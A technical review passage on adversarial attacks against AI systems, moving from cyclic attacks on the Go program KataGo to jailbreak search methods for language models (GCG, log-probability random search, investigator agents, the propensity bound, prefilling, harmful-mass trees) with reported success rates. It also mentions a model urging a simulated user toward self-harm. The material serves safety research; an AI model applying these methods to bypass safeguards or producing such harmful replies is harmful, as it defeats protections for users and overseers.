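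The adversary's value network estimated the adversary's chance of winning these games at 98.6%, and the adversary won 98.8% of them. A network trained on such games could therefore predict the outcome from the board. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's estimates fail because the games are so unlike those in its self-play.

KataGo's policy and value outputs fail differently because they predict different things. Without search, KataGo draws its moves from the policy, so the policy predicts those moves almost perfectly, however bad they are. The value output predicts the result of the game, which also depends on the opponent, and nothing guarantees that this prediction is right.

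David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that when a group forms a loop, the network passes information around it without tracking where it started, and so counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as very safe. An experiment by Tseng and colleagues with another Go program fits the idea that the loop itself causes the error. In a position that Black was winning, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to a correct 1.7%.

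### Whether low confidence would have revealed the weakness

A tester who looked for positions where KataGo was unsure of winning would probably have missed this weakness. Loops are very rare in normal play, so a collection of self-play games would contain few of them. KataGo's 99% estimate of winning would also put them near the end of a list ranked by uncertainty, as happens with confidently misclassified images.

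Even with records of lost games, a tester who looks for low-confidence positions might miss the decisive mistake. In a sample of 25 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, its last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. If KataGo's estimated chance of winning falls only one move before the capture, the low-confidence positions come after the decisive mistake. Comparing several programs wouldn't necessarily help, because people have beaten many of them with cyclic attacks. KataGo's search has a setting that accounts for the network's own uncertainty, but Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won with it switched on.

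Other signals might have worked better. A sudden drop from 99% is a good reason to examine the preceding moves, though someone first has to produce a game that contains one. A tester could also look for positions where quick and long searches disagree. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. But comparing searches would also miss some failures. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

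### Defenses

In December 2022, Wu began using positions based on the cyclic attack to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against the new network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two others. One alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In each case they trained new adversaries with the same gray-box method:

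| Victim | Visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

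The 467% figure for the transformer is misleading because Tseng and colleagues trained that program only briefly and the figure includes the original adversary's training. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself. Its defeat suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead.

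All the attacks in the table are cyclic, with variations that make little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind, the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Wu added examples of this attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary's win rate fell to 0% at 512 visits and the older cyclic adversary's fell to 3% at 4,096. The new cyclic adversary in the table still won most of its games.

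The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Searches that need less computing could give defenders more attacks to train on. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which a program plays badly, without using gradients or training an adversary.

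A more recent network design mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that it cut the probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, not against an adversary trained to beat the new network. KataGo's defenses had also worked well against old attacks, so this result doesn't show how well the design would resist a new one.

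## Searching for prompts that raise the probability of a chosen output

The adversary that beat KataGo used the program's move probabilities to predict its replies. With a language model, an attacker can choose the reply first and then look for a prompt that makes the model likely to write it. If y* is the chosen output, the search looks for a prompt x that solves

$$\max_x\ \log p(y^*\mid x)=\max_x\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

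The chosen output can be a whole harmful sentence, but it is more often the opening of a compliant answer, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. In both cases the search aims for a specific output, unlike attacks that just try to raise a model's entropy.

### Why a graded score helps

Suppose an attacker improves a prompt in two steps, and the probability of the chosen output rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 0.3.

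| Prompt | Probability of the output | Log-probability | Chance of seeing it in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.01 | −4.6 | 9.6% |
| Third | 0.3 | −1.2 | 97% |

If the attacker samples ten replies to each of the first two prompts, there is a 90% chance that all twenty are refusals. An attacker who sees only those replies has no reason to prefer the second prompt, although it is a hundred times more likely to produce the chosen output. The log-probability of that output shows the difference after one pass per prompt, so the attacker knows to keep the second prompt and change it further.

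If nearly every reply is a refusal with a score of zero, the scores can't show which prompts came closest. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. For each of four requests about making drugs or chemical weapons, they used prompts from an attacker model to sample about 5,100 replies from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, and none passed a strict judge. A version fine-tuned to stop refusing had at least an 89% chance of producing an answer within 16 tries, so the model was capable of answering.

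### Gradient-guided search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) popularized this kind of search with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and replaces them one at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Each position has tens of thousands of possible replacements, too many to test. With white-box access, the attacker can compute a gradient that estimates how much each replacement would help. The estimate is rough because tokens are discrete, so GCG tests a batch of promising replacements by running the model on each, then keeps the best.

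*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) collected earlier results for GCG on Llama-2-Chat, a family of Meta models with extensive safety training. Success rates ranged from 30% to 54% across different model sizes, requests and judges.

Early GCG studies also used a crude judge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I apologize" and "illegal". This rule counts a page of gibberish as a success and rejects a detailed harmful answer if it mentions that the activity is illegal.

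### Random search on log-probabilities

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need the gradient. Their search randomly changes a string at the end of the prompt and keeps each change that raises the log-probability of an agreeable first word in the response. The search needs only gray-box access. The rest of the prompt is a handwritten template that they used for every request to a given model.

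The tests used 50 harmful requests and counted replies as successes only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated them 10 out of 10. Some runs started the search from a string that had already worked on an easier request, a method called self-transfer.

| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
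| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The search could take up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 steps, and under a tenth needed 4,000. Running 4,000 steps on Llama 3 took about 21 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

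The first two columns are nearly a controlled comparison, with the same model, template and judge, but they differ in more than the probability signal. The template alone has no added string and gets far fewer tries. A cleaner baseline would try the same number of random strings and send sampled replies to the judge, without using any log-probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2 7B that extra tries can matter a lot. Extra tries seem unlikely to explain all of the rise from 0% to 100% on Llama 3, but the experiment can't show how much they explain.

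The table also shows that the template can matter more than the search. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, search and self-transfer raised the success rate from 8% to only 12%, while a different template reached 90% without any search. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely and search barely improved it. The custom template reached 72% without search, but Andriushchenko and colleagues had refined it by hand while watching the log-probabilities on one example, so the log-probabilities contributed to that result too.

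The search was harder on OpenAI's models because the log-probabilities they returned were noisy, even with a fixed random seed. With this noise, a search that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some changes that only appeared to help by chance.

### A likely opening and a harmful answer

All these searches raise the probability of an opening o, while the attacker wants a harmful answer. The two are related by

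$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)+P(\text{not }o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\text{not }o)$$

The search ranks prompts only by P(o | x), the probability that the reply to prompt x begins with the chosen opening o. Suppose one prompt gives the opening a probability of 0.3, and a tenth of the replies that begin this way are harmful. Another gives it a probability of 0.05, and nine tenths of those replies are harmful. If no other replies are harmful, the first prompt produces harm 3% of the time and the second 4.5%, but the search ranks the first higher. The ranking also doesn't account for harmful replies that begin differently.

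Andriushchenko and colleagues found that very long added strings often led the model to begin agreeably and then answer an unrelated question. On Gemma 7B, the longest strings they tried had the lowest success rate, but not the lowest log-probability for the opening word.

Their experiments on Anthropic's Claude models measure the effect more directly, because there they could fix the opening of the reply in advance, effectively setting P(o | x) to 1. With one try per request, this raised the success rate on Claude 3 Haiku from 0% to 96%. On Claude 2.1 the rate rose only to 14%. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would have reported 68% on Claude 2.1, so most of the replies without such a phrase were still not harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4.

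### Investigator agents

GCG and random search typically start afresh for each request, and the strings they find are often gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train a second language model, the investigator, to write prompts in ordinary language. Given a target text y, it proposes a prompt x, and its reward is the target model's log-probability log p(y | x). The training has three stages:

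1. **Working backwards.** The researchers send many prompts to the target model, record its replies, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. After this stage it writes prompts on the right topic, but they often fail to produce the exact text.
2. **Preferring what works.** The investigator writes several prompts for the same text. The target's log-probability of the text determines which prompt in each pair is better, and further training makes the investigator favor the better ones.
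3. **Looking for other strategies.** The second stage tends to settle on one trick. The researchers therefore repeat it with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator were likely to write.

The usual strategy was to ask the target model to repeat the text. This makes the text very probable but reveals little, since the prompt already contains any harmful content. Fixing the output in advance clearly misdirected the search here. The penalty in stage three led to other strategies, such as opening with a summary that the chosen text naturally continues.

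The investigator got Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce 98.8% of 574 harmful sentences exactly. It also succeeded on all 50 harmful requests when Li and colleagues counted the best of 25 prompts for each. The target text for these requests was again an agreeable opening. They added a judge's verdict to the reward so that the investigator couldn't earn it with harmless replies that began agreeably.

On the harmful requests, success rose from 42% after stage one to 98% after stage two, which introduced training on the log-probability. Stage two also added the judge's verdict to the reward, so the log-probability may not account for the whole increase. The 42% also partly reflects log-probabilities, because Li and colleagues always used them to choose among the 25 candidate prompts.

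The gains were much smaller on two other tasks. In one, the investigator had to get the model to state common misconceptions, and success rose from 81.7% to 83.7%. In the other, it had to elicit signs of various personality disorders, and success rose from 75.5% to 80.6%. These behaviors were evidently easy to elicit without the second stage. The judge may also have counted too many responses as successes. For the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the paper's example is a first-person story about being bitten, which the model simply continues.

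These two tasks define the behavior by a written criterion rather than a fixed target text. One model first writes a reply that would meet the criterion, and the investigator then searches for a prompt that makes the target likely to produce that reply. Li and colleagues also tried skipping the invented reply and rewarding prompts only for the judge's assessment of what the target wrote, which worked significantly worse. This is some of the better evidence that the target's own probabilities help, because the simpler method also used a graded score, but one from the judge.

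### The propensity bound

The target might never write a given invented reply, even when it would readily write another just as harmful. In June 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab where several of the same researchers work, introduced a reward called the propensity bound (PRBO), which covers all such replies together.

Let S(x, y) be a judge's score for reply y, shifted so that a perfect example of the behavior gets 0 and anything less gets a negative number. With a positive weight λ, exp(λS) is 1 for a perfect example and smaller for the rest. Its average over the target's replies,

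$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\bigr],$$

measures how often the target shows the behavior, with some credit for near misses. Burzyński and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, used a 100-point scale and λ = 1.1. An answer 10 points short of perfect then counts for only about 1/60,000, so Z is mostly the probability of a nearly perfect answer.

Sampling from the target to estimate Z would yield almost nothing but refusals. PRBO therefore samples from a proposal q, a modified version of the target that shows the behavior readily, and corrects for the difference:

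$$\log Z(x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\bigl[\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The equality is importance sampling, and it holds if q gives nonzero probability to every reply that p does. If q gives some of those replies zero probability, the middle expression is smaller than log Z, but the bound still holds. The inequality is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downward, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The reward for the investigator's prompt is the expression in the last brackets, computed for one reply drawn from q.

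For example, suppose that a prompt leads the target to write harmful reply A with probability 0.0001, harmful reply B with probability 0.000001, and otherwise a refusal. Both harmful replies are perfect examples, and refusals count for practically nothing. Then Z is 0.000101 and log Z is −9.2. If the proposal writes A and B half the time each, the bound is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.5}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.000001}{0.5}\approx-10.8,$$

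which corresponds to a probability of 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. The bound is too low because the proposal writes B far too often. It would be exact if the proposal wrote A and B in the same 100-to-1 ratio as the target.

The bound holds only on average. A single sample of reply A gives a reward of −8.5, which is above the true value of −9.2, so supporting a claim about how often a behavior occurs takes many samples.

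A later version of PRBO also draws one reply from the unmodified target. It takes the larger of two rewards, the proposal's and λS for the target's own reply, and subtracts log 2. The result is still a lower bound, because the average of two estimates of Z is at least half the larger one. This version helps once the prompts start to work, because the target's own successful replies then earn full reward.

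Transluce used the method to find rare behavior in ordinary conversation. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that presents the lab to job seekers, the targets included Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and some models encouraged self-harm after ordinary-seeming prompts. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce co-founder Schwettmann describes a case in which Qwen told a simulated user in despair to injure themselves. She adds that such searches don't show how likely these situations are in real use. PRBO bounds how often the model misbehaves after a given prompt but doesn't measure how common that prompt is.

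### Testing PRBO against training without it

Burzyński and colleagues compared PRBO with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the investigator's only reward is the judge's score for the target's actual reply. They also tested a method of their own, a curriculum of models. They fine-tuned the target to stop refusing, trained the investigator against this easier version, and then weakened the fine-tuning in steps until the investigator faced the original model. The curriculum requires white-box access but does not use log-probabilities.

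Each investigator trained on eight requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, explosives or drugs. The researchers then tested it on 39 new ones, with one reply per prompt. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Target | Judge's score only | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

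On Gemma, PRBO did far better than the judge's score alone. Two of the three judge-only runs had essentially no success, as one would expect if the investigator saw only refusals and had nothing to learn from. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, PRBO added only about six percentage points. Many of the requests already worked on that model without reinforcement learning, so the judge's score was informative from the start.

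PRBO did badly when each investigator trained on a single request. Burzyński and colleagues chose four hard requests for each of three targets (Gemma with reasoning, Gemma without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b). PRBO had any real success in only one of the twelve cases, with a 10% success rate. The judge-only method also had real success in only one, with a rate of 16%. The curriculum had a higher average success rate than both methods in all twelve cases, though its averages ranged from under 1% to 61%. On three easier requests to gpt-oss-120b, judge-only training succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, and PRBO almost never did.

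The PRBO investigator often still refused to write attack prompts at the end of training. Burzyński and colleagues tried two remedies on one request. Starting from an investigator that didn't refuse produced some success in one of three runs, and using four times as many samples per step produced no success.

In other cases, the target complied but its answers didn't meet all of the judge's criteria. For one drug request to Gemma, 96% of replies after PRBO training met at least one of the six criteria, but none met all six. One possible explanation is that vague answers are more probable under the original target than detailed ones, so a prompt that produces vague answers can gain more reward from their probability than it loses on the judge's score. This trade-off depends on λ, and PRBO was very sensitive to its value. In a test on another request, only two of 17 settings had any success,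 and only one had a success rate above 1%.

These experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the probability signal. PRBO also draws replies from a weakened model, which the judge-only method doesn't do, and the researchers had trained the judge-only investigator not to refuse, which gave it an initial advantage. The curriculum's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a graded signal, which either the target's probabilities or a series of easier targets can supply.

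### Closed models and black-box attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues could run their search on GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had begun returning log-probabilities in December 2023. Outsiders now have less access to them, since GPT-5.2 returns log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off and Claude models return none. Reasoning also makes the search harder because the first word of an answer depends on the reasoning before it. The word's probability is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, which can't be computed in a single pass.

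Investigators and PRBO require even more access, because they must score text that the target did not write, and the usual interface returns log-probabilities only for the target's own output. A company that withholds log-probabilities can still use all these methods on its own models, so the restriction affects outside attackers and independent testers.

An attacker can run the search on one model and use the resulting prompts on another. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a string they had optimized on GPT-4 and added it to their prompt template for Claude. With one try per request, the string raised the success rate from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet. But it didn't help on Claude 2.0, where the template alone already reached 92%, and the attack never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus.

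Li and colleagues' prompts for Llama 3.1 8B worked on 98% of requests to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o and Claude figures fell to 8% and 0% when the investigator's first training stage used synthetic conversations instead of real ones. The real conversations may include jailbreaks that people wrote, so the investigator may have learned from those jailbreaks what worked on the closed models.

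Black-box attacks can do well without any probabilities. Burzyński and colleagues reached their 56.4% on gpt-oss-120b using only the judge's scores of finished replies. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite results for an attack in which another language model rewrites requests to be more persuasive. It succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-Chat 7B with ten tries and on 46% with one. A black-box attacker can also create a graded signal by starting with easier requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a recent attack on safety classifiers that Burzyński and colleagues describe, starts with corrupted versions of a harmful request and restores the original text step by step as the attack improves.

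Newer closed models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every frontier system it tested. Finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, compares how four leading models handle requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI built roughly 1,500 attacks on the models by combining publicly known jailbreaks and a few of its own, partly at random and partly on an expert's advice, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode about the project, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Hundreds of them worked as universal jailbreaks, which succeed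 across many requests, on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Both models might still be vulnerable to a search that adapts to their responses, since KataGo's defenses also stopped known attacks but then lost to adversaries trained against them.

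## Mapping the continuations a refusing model could still produce

The searches in the previous section change the prompt until the model complies. A tester can also leave the prompt alone and examine replies the model could give but rarely does. Safety tests often use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so yields a single reply. If that reply is a refusal, the prompt counts as safe, even if one in five sampled replies would be harmful.

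In October 2026, Kapoor and colleagues introduced bounded continuation analysis, a way to estimate how likely a model is to produce a harmful continuation of a prompt it has refused. The method follows the most likely continuations of the prompt for a few tokens and adds up the probabilities of those that a judge labels harmful.

### Building the tree

The tester builds a tree of possible replies as follows:

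1. Run the model on the prompt and read its next-token probabilities. Keep the most probable tokens, as few as it takes to reach a total probability of α, but never more than k.
2. Add each kept token to the prompt and repeat the first step, until the partial replies are L tokens long. These partial replies are the leaves of the tree.
3. Have a judge label each leaf as harmful or not.
4. Multiply the token probabilities along the path to each harmful leaf, and add up the results:

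$$H(x)=\sum_{\text{harmful leaves }y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{L}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Kapoor and colleagues used α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8. Two branches at each of eight steps give at most 2⁸ = 256 leaves. Their judge was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model.

In an invented tree two tokens deep, the first token is "I" with probability 0.90 or "Sure" with probability 0.06. After "I" comes "cannot" (0.95) or "can" (0.03), and after "Sure" comes a comma (0.90) or "but" (0.05). Greedy decoding produces "I cannot". If the judge counts only "I can" and "Sure," as harmful, the harmful continuations in the tree have a total probability of 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.081. The tree leaves out continuations with a total probability of 0.061, any part of which could be harmful. The true harmful probability is therefore between 0.081 and 0.142, assuming the judge is right about the leaves.

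The tree comes from an earlier tool called LLMChecker. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) used it to compute the exact probability that a reply within the tree has some property, such as copying a protected text. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma 7B had a 0.33 probability of closely following the original for five tokens, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma 2B. But a tree for Llama 2 7B, with up to 15 branches at each step and a depth of five tokens, had about 188,000 nodes and took over five hours to build. Kapoor and colleagues built trees faster by running all partial replies of the same length together, so that a tree of eight tokens takes eight rounds of computation.

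### How much probability the tree covers

If the probabilities of the kept tokens total at least 0.99 at each of the eight steps, the leaves together hold at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the model's probability. This guarantee fails if the two-branch limit stops the expansion before the total reaches 0.99. If the top two tokens total only 0.9 at each step, the tree covers 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If they total 0.8, it covers about 17%.

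The limit probably applies often. Gross and colleagues found that Gemma models needed three tokens on average to reach 90% of the probability, and Llama 2 needed more. They used ordinary prompts, and refusals are more predictable, so refusals may need fewer tokens. But a study of the jailbreak oracle, a related method, found that Llama 3.1 8B needed an average of 2.33 candidate tokens per step to reach 90% on harmful requests. That study used a temperature of 0.6, which concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so reaching 99% at a temperature of 1 would take more.

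A tester can at least calculate how much probability the tree misses, which is one minus the total probability of its leaves. The missing probability matters most when the harmful mass is small. With a tree that covers 92% of the probability, a tester can't tell whether the model's true harmful mass is 0.002 or 0.08.

### Harmful mass behind refusals

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. All four refused every request under greedy decoding. The researchers then repeated the analysis with 18 jailbreak templates and took the highest mass any template produced for each request.

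| Model | Greedy attack success rate | Harmful mass, plain request | Requests with any harmful reply, 18 templates | Highest harmful mass, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Mistral's harmful mass on plain requests was about a hundred times Llama's, although the two models looked equally safe under greedy decoding. With templates, the order changed, and both Qwen models had more harmful mass than Mistral.

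Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, however. If a prompt has a harmful mass of 0.211, ten sampled replies will include a harmful one 91% of the time, so ordinary sampling would also have revealed Mistral's problem. The 100% figures are similarly uninformative because each request was tried 1,800 times, 100 for each template. The average success rate over the same samples would probably have distinguished between the models too.

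The low figure for Llama may also be misleading. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sampled 50 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 100 plain harmful requests, and 46% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. If the average harmful mass were 0.002, that share could be at most 50 × 0.002, or 10%. Differences in the requests and the judge may explain the gap, but harmful replies outside the narrow tree could explain part of it.

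Harmful mass can rank prompts correctly even if its level is wrong. To test the ranking, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 requests with the 18 templates, giving 540 prompts per model. They sampled 100 full replies to each prompt and had a different judge, a classifier built for the HarmBench test set, label them. The rank correlation between harmful mass and the share of harmful replies was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, 0.72 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.73 for the larger. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) The association remained positive in a regression that accounted for differences in success between requests and between templates.

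This is good evidence that the model's probabilities can direct testers to promising prompts. Choosing the template with the highest harmful mass for each request succeeded 2.6 times (Mistral) to 7.4 times (Qwen2.5 7B) as often as choosing one at random. But a random choice is easy to beat, because some templates work better than others on most requests. A tester could get part of this gain by trying all 18 templates on a few requests and then using the best one everywhere.

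### Why the first few tokens are informative

An eight-token opening contains no dangerous instructions, so the judge has to guess how the reply would continue. The guess can be fairly good because safety training mostly changes how replies begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) collects the main evidence for this.

They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had no safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each position k, how much the next-token probabilities differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical:

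$$D_k=\sum_i p_{\text{chat}}(i\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(i\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(i\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The divergence between the chat model and the base model was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

Two further experiments changed the opening of the reply directly. When Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When they made the Llama chat model start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time, though it otherwise almost never did. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

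The usual training methods do little to teach a model safe behavior beyond the first few tokens of a reply. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that a base model already tends to continue a refusal consistently, so the later tokens of a refusal produce only a weak training signal, and training mainly changes the early ones.

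Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled responses with the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer in *Any-Depth Alignment*, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 harmful tokens.

Sampling can also lead a model away from its refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4, on prompts the models had refused under greedy decoding. They sampled ten replies to each prompt at a temperature of 2. Between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model and test set, produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal, though not all such replies are harmful. For Qwen2.5 7B, 43% of the samples differed from the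 greedy reply within the first four tokens.

Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 256 examples of harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through. The model then gave harmful replies 2.8% of the time when its response was made to start with five harmful tokens, and 4.5% of the time with 40. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at token positions 20 to 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, which changes their probabilities throughout the reasoning and the answer.

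An eight-token tree would overestimate the probability that such models give to harmful replies, because a reply can start by agreeing and still turn into a refusal. Reasoning models are also a problem because their first eight tokens are normally part of the reasoning and may reveal little about the answer.

A model that complies may still give a useless answer. Beyer and colleagues found that replies to attacks fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant answers that were irrelevant or incomplete, and harmful answers. The GCG attack made refusals rarer but didn't make the remaining replies more harmful. A short tree is enough to identify a refusal, but hardly enough to tell a useless answer from a harmful one.

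### Using harmful mass to guide a search

Kapoor and colleagues also used harmful mass to search for new prompts. They modified Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. In each of three rounds, this model writes two variants of every surviving prompt, and the search keeps the best three. Their version differs from ordinary TAP only in ranking prompts by harmful mass instead of by a judge's rating of the target's replies.

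Each version made 120 runs against each of four models. A run succeeded if a judge rated a reply 10 out of 10. The researchers counted successes in two ways, first if any prompt in the search worked, and then only if the prompt the search finally selected worked.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-guided search | 57.0% | 64.2% | 33.3% | 65.8% |
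| Mass-guided search, any prompt | 58.3% | 73.3% | 38.3% | 62.5% |
| Mass-guided search, mass selects the final prompt | 24.1% | 31.7% | 17.5% | 36.7% |
| Only judge-guided search succeeds | 19.6% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| Only mass-guided search succeeds | 21.6% | 17.5% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| At least one of the two succeeds | 78.4% | 81.7% | 51.7% | 74.2% |

Mass-guided search found slightly more jailbreaks than judge-guided search on three of the four models, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The largest difference was on DeepSeek, where only the mass-guided search succeeded in 21 of the 120 pairs of runs and only the judge-guided search succeeded in 10. If the two searches were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The splits were 22 to 16 on Qwen and 10 to 14 on Mistral. On Llama, the percentages fit a split of 11 to 10 among 51 pairs,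 not the 120 that the paper reports. Over all four models, the split is 64 to 50, and one at least this uneven would occur by chance more than 20% of the time.

Mass-guided search also showed no advantage in a second experiment, which used PAIR, an attack that refines one prompt up to ten times. It found fewer jailbreaks than judge-guided search on Llama (51.7% against 56.9%), DeepSeek (46.2% against 48.1%) and Mistral (43.8% against 53.8%), and about the same on Qwen.

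The drop in success when harmful mass also selected the final prompt is much too large to be chance. On DeepSeek, success fell from 73.3% (88 runs) to 31.7% (38 runs), and PAIR showed the same pattern on every model. The likely cause is that an agreeable opening doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, which also misled the log-probability attacks. Harmful mass is good enough to keep a promising prompt among the best three, but replies to the prompt with the highest mass often begin agreeably and then fall short of 10 out of 10. When the judge made the final selection, success returned to 73.3%, as it had to, because the same judge defined success and would always choose a prompt whose reply it had rated 10.

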